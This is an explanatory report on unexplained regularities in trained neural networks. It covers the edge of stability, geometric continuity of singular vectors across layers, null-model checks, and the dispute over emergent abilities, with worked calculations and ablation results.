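# Unexplained Regularities in Trained Neural Networks and How Researchers Should Handle Them

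## What counts as an unexplained regularity

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers often find patterns in the final weights, or in the quantities that the network computes on the way to its output. A regularity is a pattern that recurs across trained networks and that nobody designed into them. It is unexplained until someone can show why training produces it.

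In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that Kepler, Boyle and Hooke found their laws as regularities in measurements, and that the deeper principles came later. They also think neural networks are unusually easy to study this way because researchers can record every weight and intermediate value. In their view, the difficulty is in how the data, architecture and training rule interact.

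The literature uses the word "phenomenon" more often than "regularity". The organisers of *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, wanted work that isolates a phenomenon, describes it quantitatively and then replicates or falsifies it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) adopts the workshop's definition, "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that can be isolated and analysed, but disputes how many such phenomena deserve study for their own sake. A regularity is slightly different because it has to recur but need not be unusual. Some regularities are present in nearly every language model in use.

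### Bugs, scores and designed properties

A bug is a mistake in the training code or the measurement, and fixing it makes the pattern go away. A pattern that recurs across laboratories may still come from a bug, because many laboratories share the same software.

A benchmark score measures how well one model did on one task. Scores become evidence of a regularity only when they form a pattern across many networks. The best-known example is the scaling law, in which a network's loss (its average error) on data outside the training set falls along a predictable curve as computing power, data and network size grow. The Science of Deep Learning workshop's 2026 *Call for Papers* asked for "new phenomena or empirical regularities", gave scaling laws as an example, and explicitly welcomed work that does not improve state-of-the-art performance.

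Designed properties follow from the definition of the network. For example, many networks contain a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares adding up to one, so finding that the shares always add up to one is not a discovery. The boundary between designed properties and regularities is not always clear. In networks without nonlinear steps, a certain difference between the weight matrices of neighbouring layers stays constant throughout an idealised form of training. Simon and colleagues recount that this first looked like a curiosity, and that theorists later showed it follows from symmetries in how the weights enter the function. No engineer intended this property, so it is fair to count it as a regularity, but it is fully explained.

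Given a network's weights and an input, anyone can compute every intermediate value exactly, and the same is true of every training update. In a sense this arithmetic explains everything the network does, but Jeffares and van der Schaar do not consider it an explanation worth having, because it contains no general principle that would carry over to another network.

### How training works

Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, L. The gradient ∇L lists how fast L would change with each weight, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that move:

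w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training data for every step. This takes a lot of computation, so practitioners nearly always compute the gradient on a small random batch instead, which makes the procedure stochastic.

Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady gradients then moves about as fast as a weight with large ones. Because Adam does this division separately for each coordinate, the path of training depends on the axes used to describe the weights, unlike in plain gradient descent.

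Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the usual rule multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient updates would shrink to about 37% of its original size in 10,000 steps. AdamW adds this form of weight decay to Adam.

A network's initial weights and the order of its training batches are random. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much variation chance produces. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained a 16-layer network on images of handwritten digits and averaged most of their results over three seeds. From a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, researchers can also see when a pattern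 arose and whether it is there at the end.

### Five stages of understanding

A regularity can be very striking and hardly understood at all. Understanding comes in stages, and it pays to keep five of them apart.

1. Described. Someone has measured the pattern in at least one set of networks and stated it precisely enough for others to look for it.
2. Reproduced elsewhere. The pattern appears again with other architectures, data or optimisers, preferably in other hands.
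3. Predicted in new settings. A rule gives the right value, or the right absence, for a case that nobody had yet measured.
4. Controlled by intervention. Changing one ingredient makes the pattern appear, vanish or move as expected.
5. Derived from theory. The pattern follows mathematically from the architecture, the data and the training rule, under assumptions that real networks meet at least roughly.

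Wolfram Cloud's *What generic regularities exist in trained vs. untrained networks?*, a rough working notebook, contains a regularity at the first stage, the general claim that the distribution of weights broadens during training. Its code trains five tiny networks of 169 weights each, with different seeds, to fit a step-shaped function, and stores 1,501 checkpoints of each run. The notebook lists other widths, depths and target functions as things still to try.

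Regularities also do not always pass through the stages in order. Scaling laws let engineers forecast a network's loss before training it, which puts them at the third stage. But Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet robustly predict, from the data and the architecture, how steeply loss will fall with scale.

### The edge of stability as an example

"Unexplained" is a matter of degree, as a pattern in the curvature of the loss shows. Curvature limits the step size that gradient descent can use. On the one-dimensional loss L(x) = ½ax², which has curvature a, each step of size η multiplies x by (1 − ηa). If a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8 and x converges to the minimum at 0. If η is raised to 0.11, the factor becomes −1.2 and x jumps from side to side, moving further from the minimum each time. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at a = 2/η.

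The sharpness of a loss is its curvature in the most curved direction. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness while they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent. It climbed until it reached 2/η, which is 200 at a step size of 0.01, then hovered at or just above that value. Training on a bowl-shaped loss would have diverged, but the networks' loss went up and down from step to step and still fell over the long run.

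In the same paper, the team also tested the pattern with momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step. For the classic form of momentum, the theory of bowls puts the boundary at (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over, and the sharpness levelled off there as well. The team also trained at a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new boundary.

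Testing the pattern in language models took longer, partly because random batches and Adam required a new definition. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined models of up to 787 million weights trained with AdamW. They replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation, removed the effect of directions in which it curves downwards, and looked for the learning rate at which the approximation diverges although real training remains stable. In one run the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so training was close to the edge. Training was often at the edge of stability, but not once the learning rate had become small enough or when the batches were too small.

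Theory explains part of this. When the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, the third-order terms of the loss push them towards regions of lower sharpness, which keeps training from diverging. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) used informal reasoning to derive from this mechanism a differential equation for the smoothed path of training, called the central flow. It predicted long training runs on several architectures with good numerical accuracy. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) has since found a limiting case in which gradient descent becomes the central flow. That derivation is not rigorous either, and Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

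There is a good theory of the ceiling on sharpness, but it doesn't explain why sharpness rises in the first place. In one image classifier that the 2021 team trained with vanishingly small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The team wrote that they did not know why, and the central-flow paper still lists the rise as unexplained. According to Simon and colleagues, proofs exist for linear networks, but no quantitative explanation fits realistic ones.

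### The parts of a transformer

A layer is one stage of a network's computation. The simplest kind multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, then applies a nonlinear function to the result. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Current language models mostly use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version in Llama, a family of openly available models that strongly influenced later ones. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector h of d numbers. Every layer then has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and each block F adds its output to the vector:

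h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The running vector h is the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a large value from one block stays until another block cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns h into a score for every possible next token.

RMSNorm is the normalisation step. It divides h by its length and multiplies by √d. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (300, 400), so a block receives the direction of the stream but not its length. (A learned scale for each coordinate usually follows.)

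Attention moves information between tokens. It runs in several parallel heads, each of which uses three matrices, Q, K and V, to turn every normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The head scores the current token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key and dividing by a constant. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares add up to one even when none of the tokens is relevant. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares, and a further matrix, O, carries the combined output of the heads back into the stream.

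The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Two matrices, Gate and Up, each expand the normalised vector, typically to three or four times its length. The block applies a smooth variant of ReLU to the Gate result, multiplies it entry by entry with the Up result, and uses the matrix Down to bring the product back to d numbers. Jeong and colleagues group the model's matrices by whether they read from the residual stream (Q, K, V, Gate and Up) or write to it (O and Down).

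### Singular values and singular vectors

A weight matrix can hold millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks it into simple pieces and ranks them by strength.

Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) into (3, −1). These two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular inputs whose outputs stay perpendicular, and SVD finds it. Scaled to length one, the input directions are v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71), and the output directions are u₁ = (0.32, 0.95) and u₂ = (0.95, −0.32). The u's and v's are the singular vectors. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches each input direction, here σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. Together they rebuild the matrix:

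W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

The first piece has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the second (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to W.

Many papers report eigenvalues of WᵀW (W-transpose times W) instead. In the example, WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and it turns (1, 1) into (45, 45) and (1, −1) into (5, −5). Its eigenvalues are therefore 45 and 5, the squares of the singular values, and its eigenvectors are v₁ and v₂. The same relation holds for any W, because the squared length of Wx equals xᵀWᵀWx. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries of W, here 50, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum of the weight matrix.

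Two conventions cause trouble in practice. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves W unchanged. Jeong and colleagues therefore ignore the sign when they compare the directions of two layers. Some authors also write the vector to the left of the matrix, as Sun and colleagues do for attention, which swaps the roles of u and v.

### Four cases

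In many deep networks, the leading singular vectors of adjacent layers point in similar directions, a pattern Jeong and colleagues call geometric continuity. To find a cause, researchers remove parts of a network or of its training and check whether the pattern remains.

Trained weight matrices often have heavy-tailed spectra, in which very large eigenvalues are far more common than in a random matrix. Some researchers fit a power law to the tail and make the testable claim that its exponent, α, indicates how good the model is.

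In transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, hold values far larger than the rest. At a handful of tokens, these values grow even larger and are called massive activations. The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive much of the attention although they carry little content. Researchers need to find out whether massive activations and attention sinks are one regularity or two.

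Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers have studied it mainly in small networks trained on artificial tasks, and it is still unclear how much of what they have learned applies to large models.

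## Checking that the measurement did not create the pattern

It is worth checking that the measurement did not create a regularity before looking for its cause. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its internal quantities still correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

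To check whether the measurement created the pattern, researchers usually make exactly the same measurement on a null model, a simple process without the claimed structure. If the result is the same, it is not evidence for the structure. Each null model removes some features of the trained network and keeps others, so researchers normally need several.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network of the same architecture shows what the architecture and input data produce without learning. In Jeong and colleagues' 16-layer network, for example, geometric continuity was 0.04 before training and 0.96 after, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

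A worse case is the automated scoring of sparse autoencoders, which often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. To score the units, researchers have a language model describe each one and then test how well the description predicts where the unit is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models, and to copies with random weights. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the largest size, 6.9 billion weights. The score fell to near chance only when each token's vector was replaced with fresh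 noise. One explanation the paper offers is that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves.

How researchers randomise the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues used the model's initial weights, and also random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The matched random weights behaved more like the trained model, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compares only with the initial weights may mistake an effect of weight size for learned structure.

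Even a clear difference from an untrained network shows only that training matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar and suggests adding comparisons with partly trained checkpoints and with networks in which only one block is random.

### Shuffled layers

To test a claim about how weights change with depth, a researcher can put the trained layers in random order and measure again. Shuffling the layers leaves every learned weight matrix intact and changes only their order.

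In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) made such a claim about SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 30 layers and 135 million weights. The paper subtracted each layer's matrix from the next layer's and correlated successive differences. The average correlation was between −0.497 and −0.505 for all seven weight types (Q, K, V, O, Gate, Up and Down). Wietrzykowski read this as a "standing wave", in which each layer partly undoes the change made by the one before, and suggested that residual connections cause it.

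However, unrelated layers give the same number. Suppose someone rolls a die three times and gets 2, 6 and 3. The successive changes are +4 and −3. The 6 is added in the first change and subtracted in the second, so a high middle roll raises the first and lowers the second. Over many repetitions, the two changes correlate at −1/2, even though the rolls are independent.

The following derivation is this report's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the entries at the same position in three successive layers, all with variance σ². If they are independent, only the middle entry contributes to the covariance of the two changes:

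Cov(x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂) = −Var(x₂) = −σ²

Each change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is −σ²/2σ² = −1/2.

Real layers may be related. Let r₁ be the correlation between layers one apart and r₂ the correlation between layers two apart. The covariance of successive changes is then σ²(2r₁ − 1 − r₂), and each change has variance 2σ²(1 − r₁), so

correlation = (2r₁ − 1 − r₂) / (2(1 − r₁))

| How the layers are related | r₁ | r₂ | Correlation of successive changes |
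|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All layers share a component | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.50 |
| Smooth change with depth | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Half the variance flips sign at every layer | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.83 |

The result is −1/2 whenever r₁ = r₂. Subtracting one layer from the next removes any shared component. Shuffling also makes r₁ and r₂ equal on average, since any two layers are then equally likely to be neighbours. The measurement therefore gives −0.50 when the order of the layers doesn't matter. A weight pattern that alternated from layer to layer would push the value lower. If that pattern accounted for just 5% of the variance, the correlation would be about −0.55.

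The null model also predicts the close agreement between the seven weight types. For independent random 576 × 576 matrices, the chance error of the correlation is only about 0.001. Small differences in variance can account for the remaining disagreement. For example, if the middle layer has 2% more variance than its two neighbours, the correlation becomes −0.505. Wietrzykowski also tried to predict each layer's weights from earlier layers. The average R² (a score whose maximum is 1) ranged from 0.909 for Gate to −0.655 for V, yet the correlation of successive changes was practically the same for both.

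The paper reports no controls for this correlation using an untrained network, shuffled layers or random matrices. Wietrzykowski computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of layers, which would approximate r₁ and r₂, but the paper omits those numbers. Without them, we cannot tell whether the layers are independent or share a component.

The paper's other findings do not depend on the standing wave. Wietrzykowski replaced each layer in turn with the average of its neighbours and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity changed by anywhere from −0.6% for layer 17 to +63,419% for layer 11. Differences that large are hard to dismiss, although the test text was only ten sentences long and the −0.6% means very little. The paper also describes training a small network in stages, with some layers trained more than others. This experiment does have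 a control, a uniformly trained network with the same 9.57 million weights and the same 656 steps. The staged network reached a validation loss of 0.127, against 0.599 for the control. The result is promising, but the paper gives a single figure for each network and no variation across seeds.

A shuffle test would not reveal a component shared by all layers, even though that would be a real regularity. If a pattern disappears after shuffling, this may only mean that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones.

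### Random matrices of the same shape

Random matrices show how much of a result comes from the size of the matrices alone. For cosine similarity there is a formula, so nobody needs to run a simulation. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it is nearly normally distributed. The average absolute value of such a quantity is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The chance level of absolute cosine similarity is therefore

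√(2/(πd))

The chance level is about 0.05 for d = 256 and 0.012 for d = 4096. The untrained network of Jeong and colleagues had d = 256, so its value of 0.04 is about what chance predicts. The same value would be more than three times the chance level at d = 4096. The V matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which has that width, have a continuity of 0.14, about 11 times chance. Jeong and colleagues describe this as "near-zero" at one point, but it is low only compared with the model's other matrices.

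The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely, and real weight vectors may break that assumption for ordinary reasons. For example, if the entries of two unrelated vectors are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers, all the entries are positive, so the cosine is about 2/π ≈ 0.64 however many dimensions there are. A few coordinates that are large in every layer would also raise the similarity. A stricter null model shuffles the entries within each trained matrix, which keeps their exact distribution but destroys their arrangement.

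The result also depends on which quantity the researcher compares. The overlap between the leading pieces of two matrices, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₁′v₁′ᵀ, is the product (u₁·u₁′)(v₁·v₁′). If the input directions agree and the output directions do not, this product is close to zero, and the matrices look unrelated entry by entry. The value of −0.50 in SmolLM2 therefore does not rule out geometric continuity in the same model.

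### Synthetic data

Researchers can also simulate data from a known process and run the whole analysis on it. This can expose errors in the analysis method, such as mistakes in fitting power laws to weight spectra. It also shows which appealing visual patterns can come from noise.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Researchers often apply it to a series of checkpoints and plot the path of training along the first two or three components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the method does to a random walk, in which every step is independent noise. With many steps and even more dimensions, component k accounts for this share of the variance:

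6/(π²k²)

The first three principal components of the random walk account for 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance, or about 83% together. Along component k, the position at step t of n follows the curve cos(πkt/n). The first component moves from one end to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The plot is smooth because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so neighbouring positions are nearly the same.

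Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then studied the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, its PCA curves were almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. This excess is the informative part of the plot. A random walk with a steady drift has the same excess, which suggests that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long stretches.

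The same issue arises when the points are layers instead of checkpoints. Jeong and colleagues plotted the leading singular vectors of Llama's 32 layers. For the matrices that read from the residual stream, except V, three components held 42% to 55% of the variance. They compared this with independent random vectors, for which the share is about 10%. That comparison rules out unrelated layers, but not a random walk from one layer to the next, for which the share would approach 83%. The smooth curve therefore shows that neighbouring layers are similar, but it is not evidence of anything more.

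Synthetic data can only exclude the processes that someone thought to simulate. If the synthetic data match the real pattern, that does not prove that the simulated process produced it. For example, ResNet-50-v2 classified 71% of its validation images correctly, which a random walk through its weights would not have achieved.

### Another metric

A pattern can also come from how researchers score outputs. Scoring the same outputs with a different metric is an easy test, but the second metric may have faults of its own. For instance, a ratio can rise because its denominator shrinks, a problem that also affects measurements of massive activations. Different metrics can also give conflicting results for the same null model. When *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison between trained and random networks, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model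 and 84% on the random one. Most of the benchmark's supervised metrics also gave higher scores to sparse autoencoders from the trained model, but one, targeted probe perturbation, gave the random network a higher score.

The best-known dispute about metrics concerns emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

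Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a simpler explanation. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, p⁵ rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden jump. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

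Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models had an accuracy above chance. The team also reviewed published claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice questions. BIG-Bench also has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so some sudden jumps will appear by chance among the many combinations. The team concluded that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, but did not argue that language models cannot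 have such abilities.

Critics replied that a smooth metric can hide a real change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) makes this argument about the Brier score, among other metrics. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Suppose every question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Steady improvement on such a metric may therefore have little to do with the ability being tested.

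Du and colleagues also proposed comparing models by pre-training loss instead of size. They concluded that abilities appear once this loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that the jumps go away under other metrics, and reports that discontinuities remain in some tasks, including French–English translation.

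### Other seeds

Both sides of this dispute mostly relied on one trained model at each size, so chance variation between seeds could have shaped their results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using 200 seeds for every network size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did poorly. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size could see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

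The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They found the same in a language model of about 500 million weights. Retraining it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so 80 times they gave its last attention layer and output matrix new random weights and continued training. On a multiple-choice exam, one group of runs scored near 0% because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The loss on the exam questions also split into groups, but the ordinary training loss did not.

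These results partly support both sides. An individual network can make a real jump, but the size at which it jumps depends partly on chance. There also seems to be a minimum size. On the addition task, no single-layer network learned to do the longer sums, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the jump during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten fully independent seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

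Probability is a continuous measure, but it can still make steady progress look like a jump because softmax is nonlinear. With two possible tokens, if the score of the right one climbs steadily from 5 below the other to 5 above it, its probability goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the rise in the middle. The team got better evidence by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposing them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so a change inside the network accounts for much of the jump. However, they picked the heads with the largest effect, and other parts of the network may also have changed.

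Metric choice is now the accepted explanation for some emergent abilities, but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, points to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. It remains an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claim of emergence with other metrics, data subsets and prompts, and looking for the mechanism.

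Training SmolLM2 again with more seeds would not have exposed the problem with the standing wave. Independent layers of equal variance give −0.50 in every run, so a hundred seeds could have made the pattern look extremely reliable.

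## Tracing smooth weights across layers to a cause

When a regularity passes these checks, researchers still have to look for its cause. The most direct way is ablation, in which they remove one ingredient at a time and train again. Geometric continuity is a good example because Jeong and colleagues have ablated many ingredients. They also had to correct one of their own controls in October 2026.

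### Earlier observations

Researchers had been reporting related patterns for several years. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, studied image classifiers with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, as in a transformer. For each block they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input, and left out the part due to the residual connection. To compare blocks i and j, they computed UⱼᵀJᵢVⱼ, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of block i and the columns of Uⱼ and Vⱼ are the leading singular vectors of block j's Jacobian. If the two blocks share their singular vectors, the result is diagonal. Almost every pair of blocks in a trained network gave a clear diagonal. Untrained networks did not, and neither did a trained network without residual connections.

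Li and Papyan also proved that, in a simplified problem with two classes and freely adjustable Jacobians, at least one lowest-loss solution has aligned singular vectors. The proof doesn't show that training will produce alignment.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) reports similar alignment in more than 30 language models. In two large Pythia models, alignment grew throughout training. Models with stronger alignment also did better on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. But the models came from different organisations and differed in data and training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that alignment improves performance.

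A Jacobian depends on the input and mixes the effects of several weight matrices. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) instead compares the weights of two layers directly. For each neuron's weight vector in one layer, its index finds the most similar vector in the other layer, then summarises these best matches in a single number, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Similarity was usually highest between adjacent layers and fell with distance, although the first and last layers were more alike than expected from this trend. Some models also had clusters of similar layers, such as layers 7 to 12 in the Up matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

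Engineers had already been using a similar regularity to compress models. The Basis Sharing method builds the matrices of several layers from one set of basis vectors, with separate coefficients for each layer. According to *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026), this compresses better than treating each layer separately.

### Measuring geometric continuity

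Jeong and colleagues use a simpler measure that looks only at the leading singular vectors. For a network with L layers, the continuity in input space is the average absolute cosine between neighbours:

C = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |v₁⁽ˡ⁾ · v₁⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾|, summed over l = 1, …, L − 1

Here v₁⁽ˡ⁾ is the leading input direction of layer l. Replacing v₁ with u₁ gives the continuity in output space. These are the averages over the 31 pairs of adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where chance would give about 0.012:

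| Matrix | Relation to the residual stream | Space measured | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | reads | input | 0.82 |
| K | reads | input | 0.77 |
| Gate | reads | input | 0.80 |
| Up | reads | input | 0.61 |
| V | reads | input | 0.13 |
| O | writes | output | 0.89 |
| Down | writes | output | 0.70 |

These figures come from the October revision, which changed a few of them slightly (V was 0.14 in the first version).

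Every matrix except V has high continuity on the side that connects to the residual stream, and most have little or none on the other side. This is reasonable because all layers share the stream's coordinates, while the coordinates inside a block are specific to that block. For example, reordering the attention heads in one layer, with a matching change to O, doesn't change the network's function, so head 5 in one layer need not correspond to head 5 in the next.

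### Why the entries can still look unrelated

Two matrices with the same leading input direction can still have almost uncorrelated entries, because the overlap of their leading pieces is a product of two cosines. The overlap adds up the products of entries in the same position, and the entry of uvᵀ in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ, so the sum splits into two factors:

Σᵢⱼ (uᵢvⱼ)(u′ᵢv′ⱼ) = (Σᵢ uᵢu′ᵢ)(Σⱼ vⱼv′ⱼ) = (u·u′)(v·v′)

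Suppose both layers have the input direction (0.6, 0.8), but their output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first layer's piece has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and the second layer's piece has rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is zero because the same numbers are in different rows. For Llama's Q matrices, the input directions have a cosine of about 0.82, but the similarity of the output directions is close to chance, so the overlap of the leading pieces is only about 0.01.

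There is a second reason. A full matrix is a sum of many pieces, and the overlap of two full matrices is

Σᵢⱼ σᵢσ′ⱼ(uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

where i and j now number the pieces. To turn this into a cosine similarity, we divide by the overall sizes of the two matrices. If the leading piece holds 2% of the sum of squared entries in each matrix, it can contribute at most 0.02 to the similarity, even when both of its directions match perfectly.

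In Llama, gate is a partial exception, with a continuity of 0.57 in output space as well. The overlap of its leading pieces could be around 0.46, though the other pieces may still dilute it.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Most of the ablations used the 16-layer network for handwritten digits. Each layer has a 256 × 256 matrix W and computes h ← h + ReLU(Wh). Jeong and colleagues trained each variant for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam. They also added up each matrix's gradients over training and measured the continuity of these sums.

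| Variant | Accuracy | Continuity of summed gradients | Continuity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections and ReLU | 97.6% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| No activation | 90.9% | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Activation that keeps only the vector's direction | 95.7% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Fixed reordering of coordinates as the activation | 91.4% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| ReLU, no residual connections | 72.7% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

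Removing the activation stops the weights from agreeing from layer to layer, but the gradients still agree. If the residual connections are removed, the gradients don't agree either. The residual connections therefore seem to be needed for the gradients to agree, while the activation seems to be needed only for the weights to agree.

**Residual connections align the gradients.** For one training example, the gradient for a layer's weights W is δhᵀ, where h is the vector entering the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh. The gradient's only input direction is therefore h. With a residual connection, the next layer receives the sum of h and the current layer's output. This sum is usually close to h, so neighbouring layers get gradients with similar input directions. Without the connection, the next layer receives only ReLU(Wh), and a random W maps h to a different direction.

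On the first backward pass, before any learning, the continuity of the gradients was already about 0.95 with residual connections and ReLU, while that of the weights was at chance. Without residual connections, the gradients' continuity started at 0.36 to 0.37. Much of that may be due to ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. After passing through ReLU, two vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers have a cosine of about 1/π ≈ 0.32. The same effect could explain why the trained weights reached 0.36 without residual connections, even though their summed gradients had almost no continuity.

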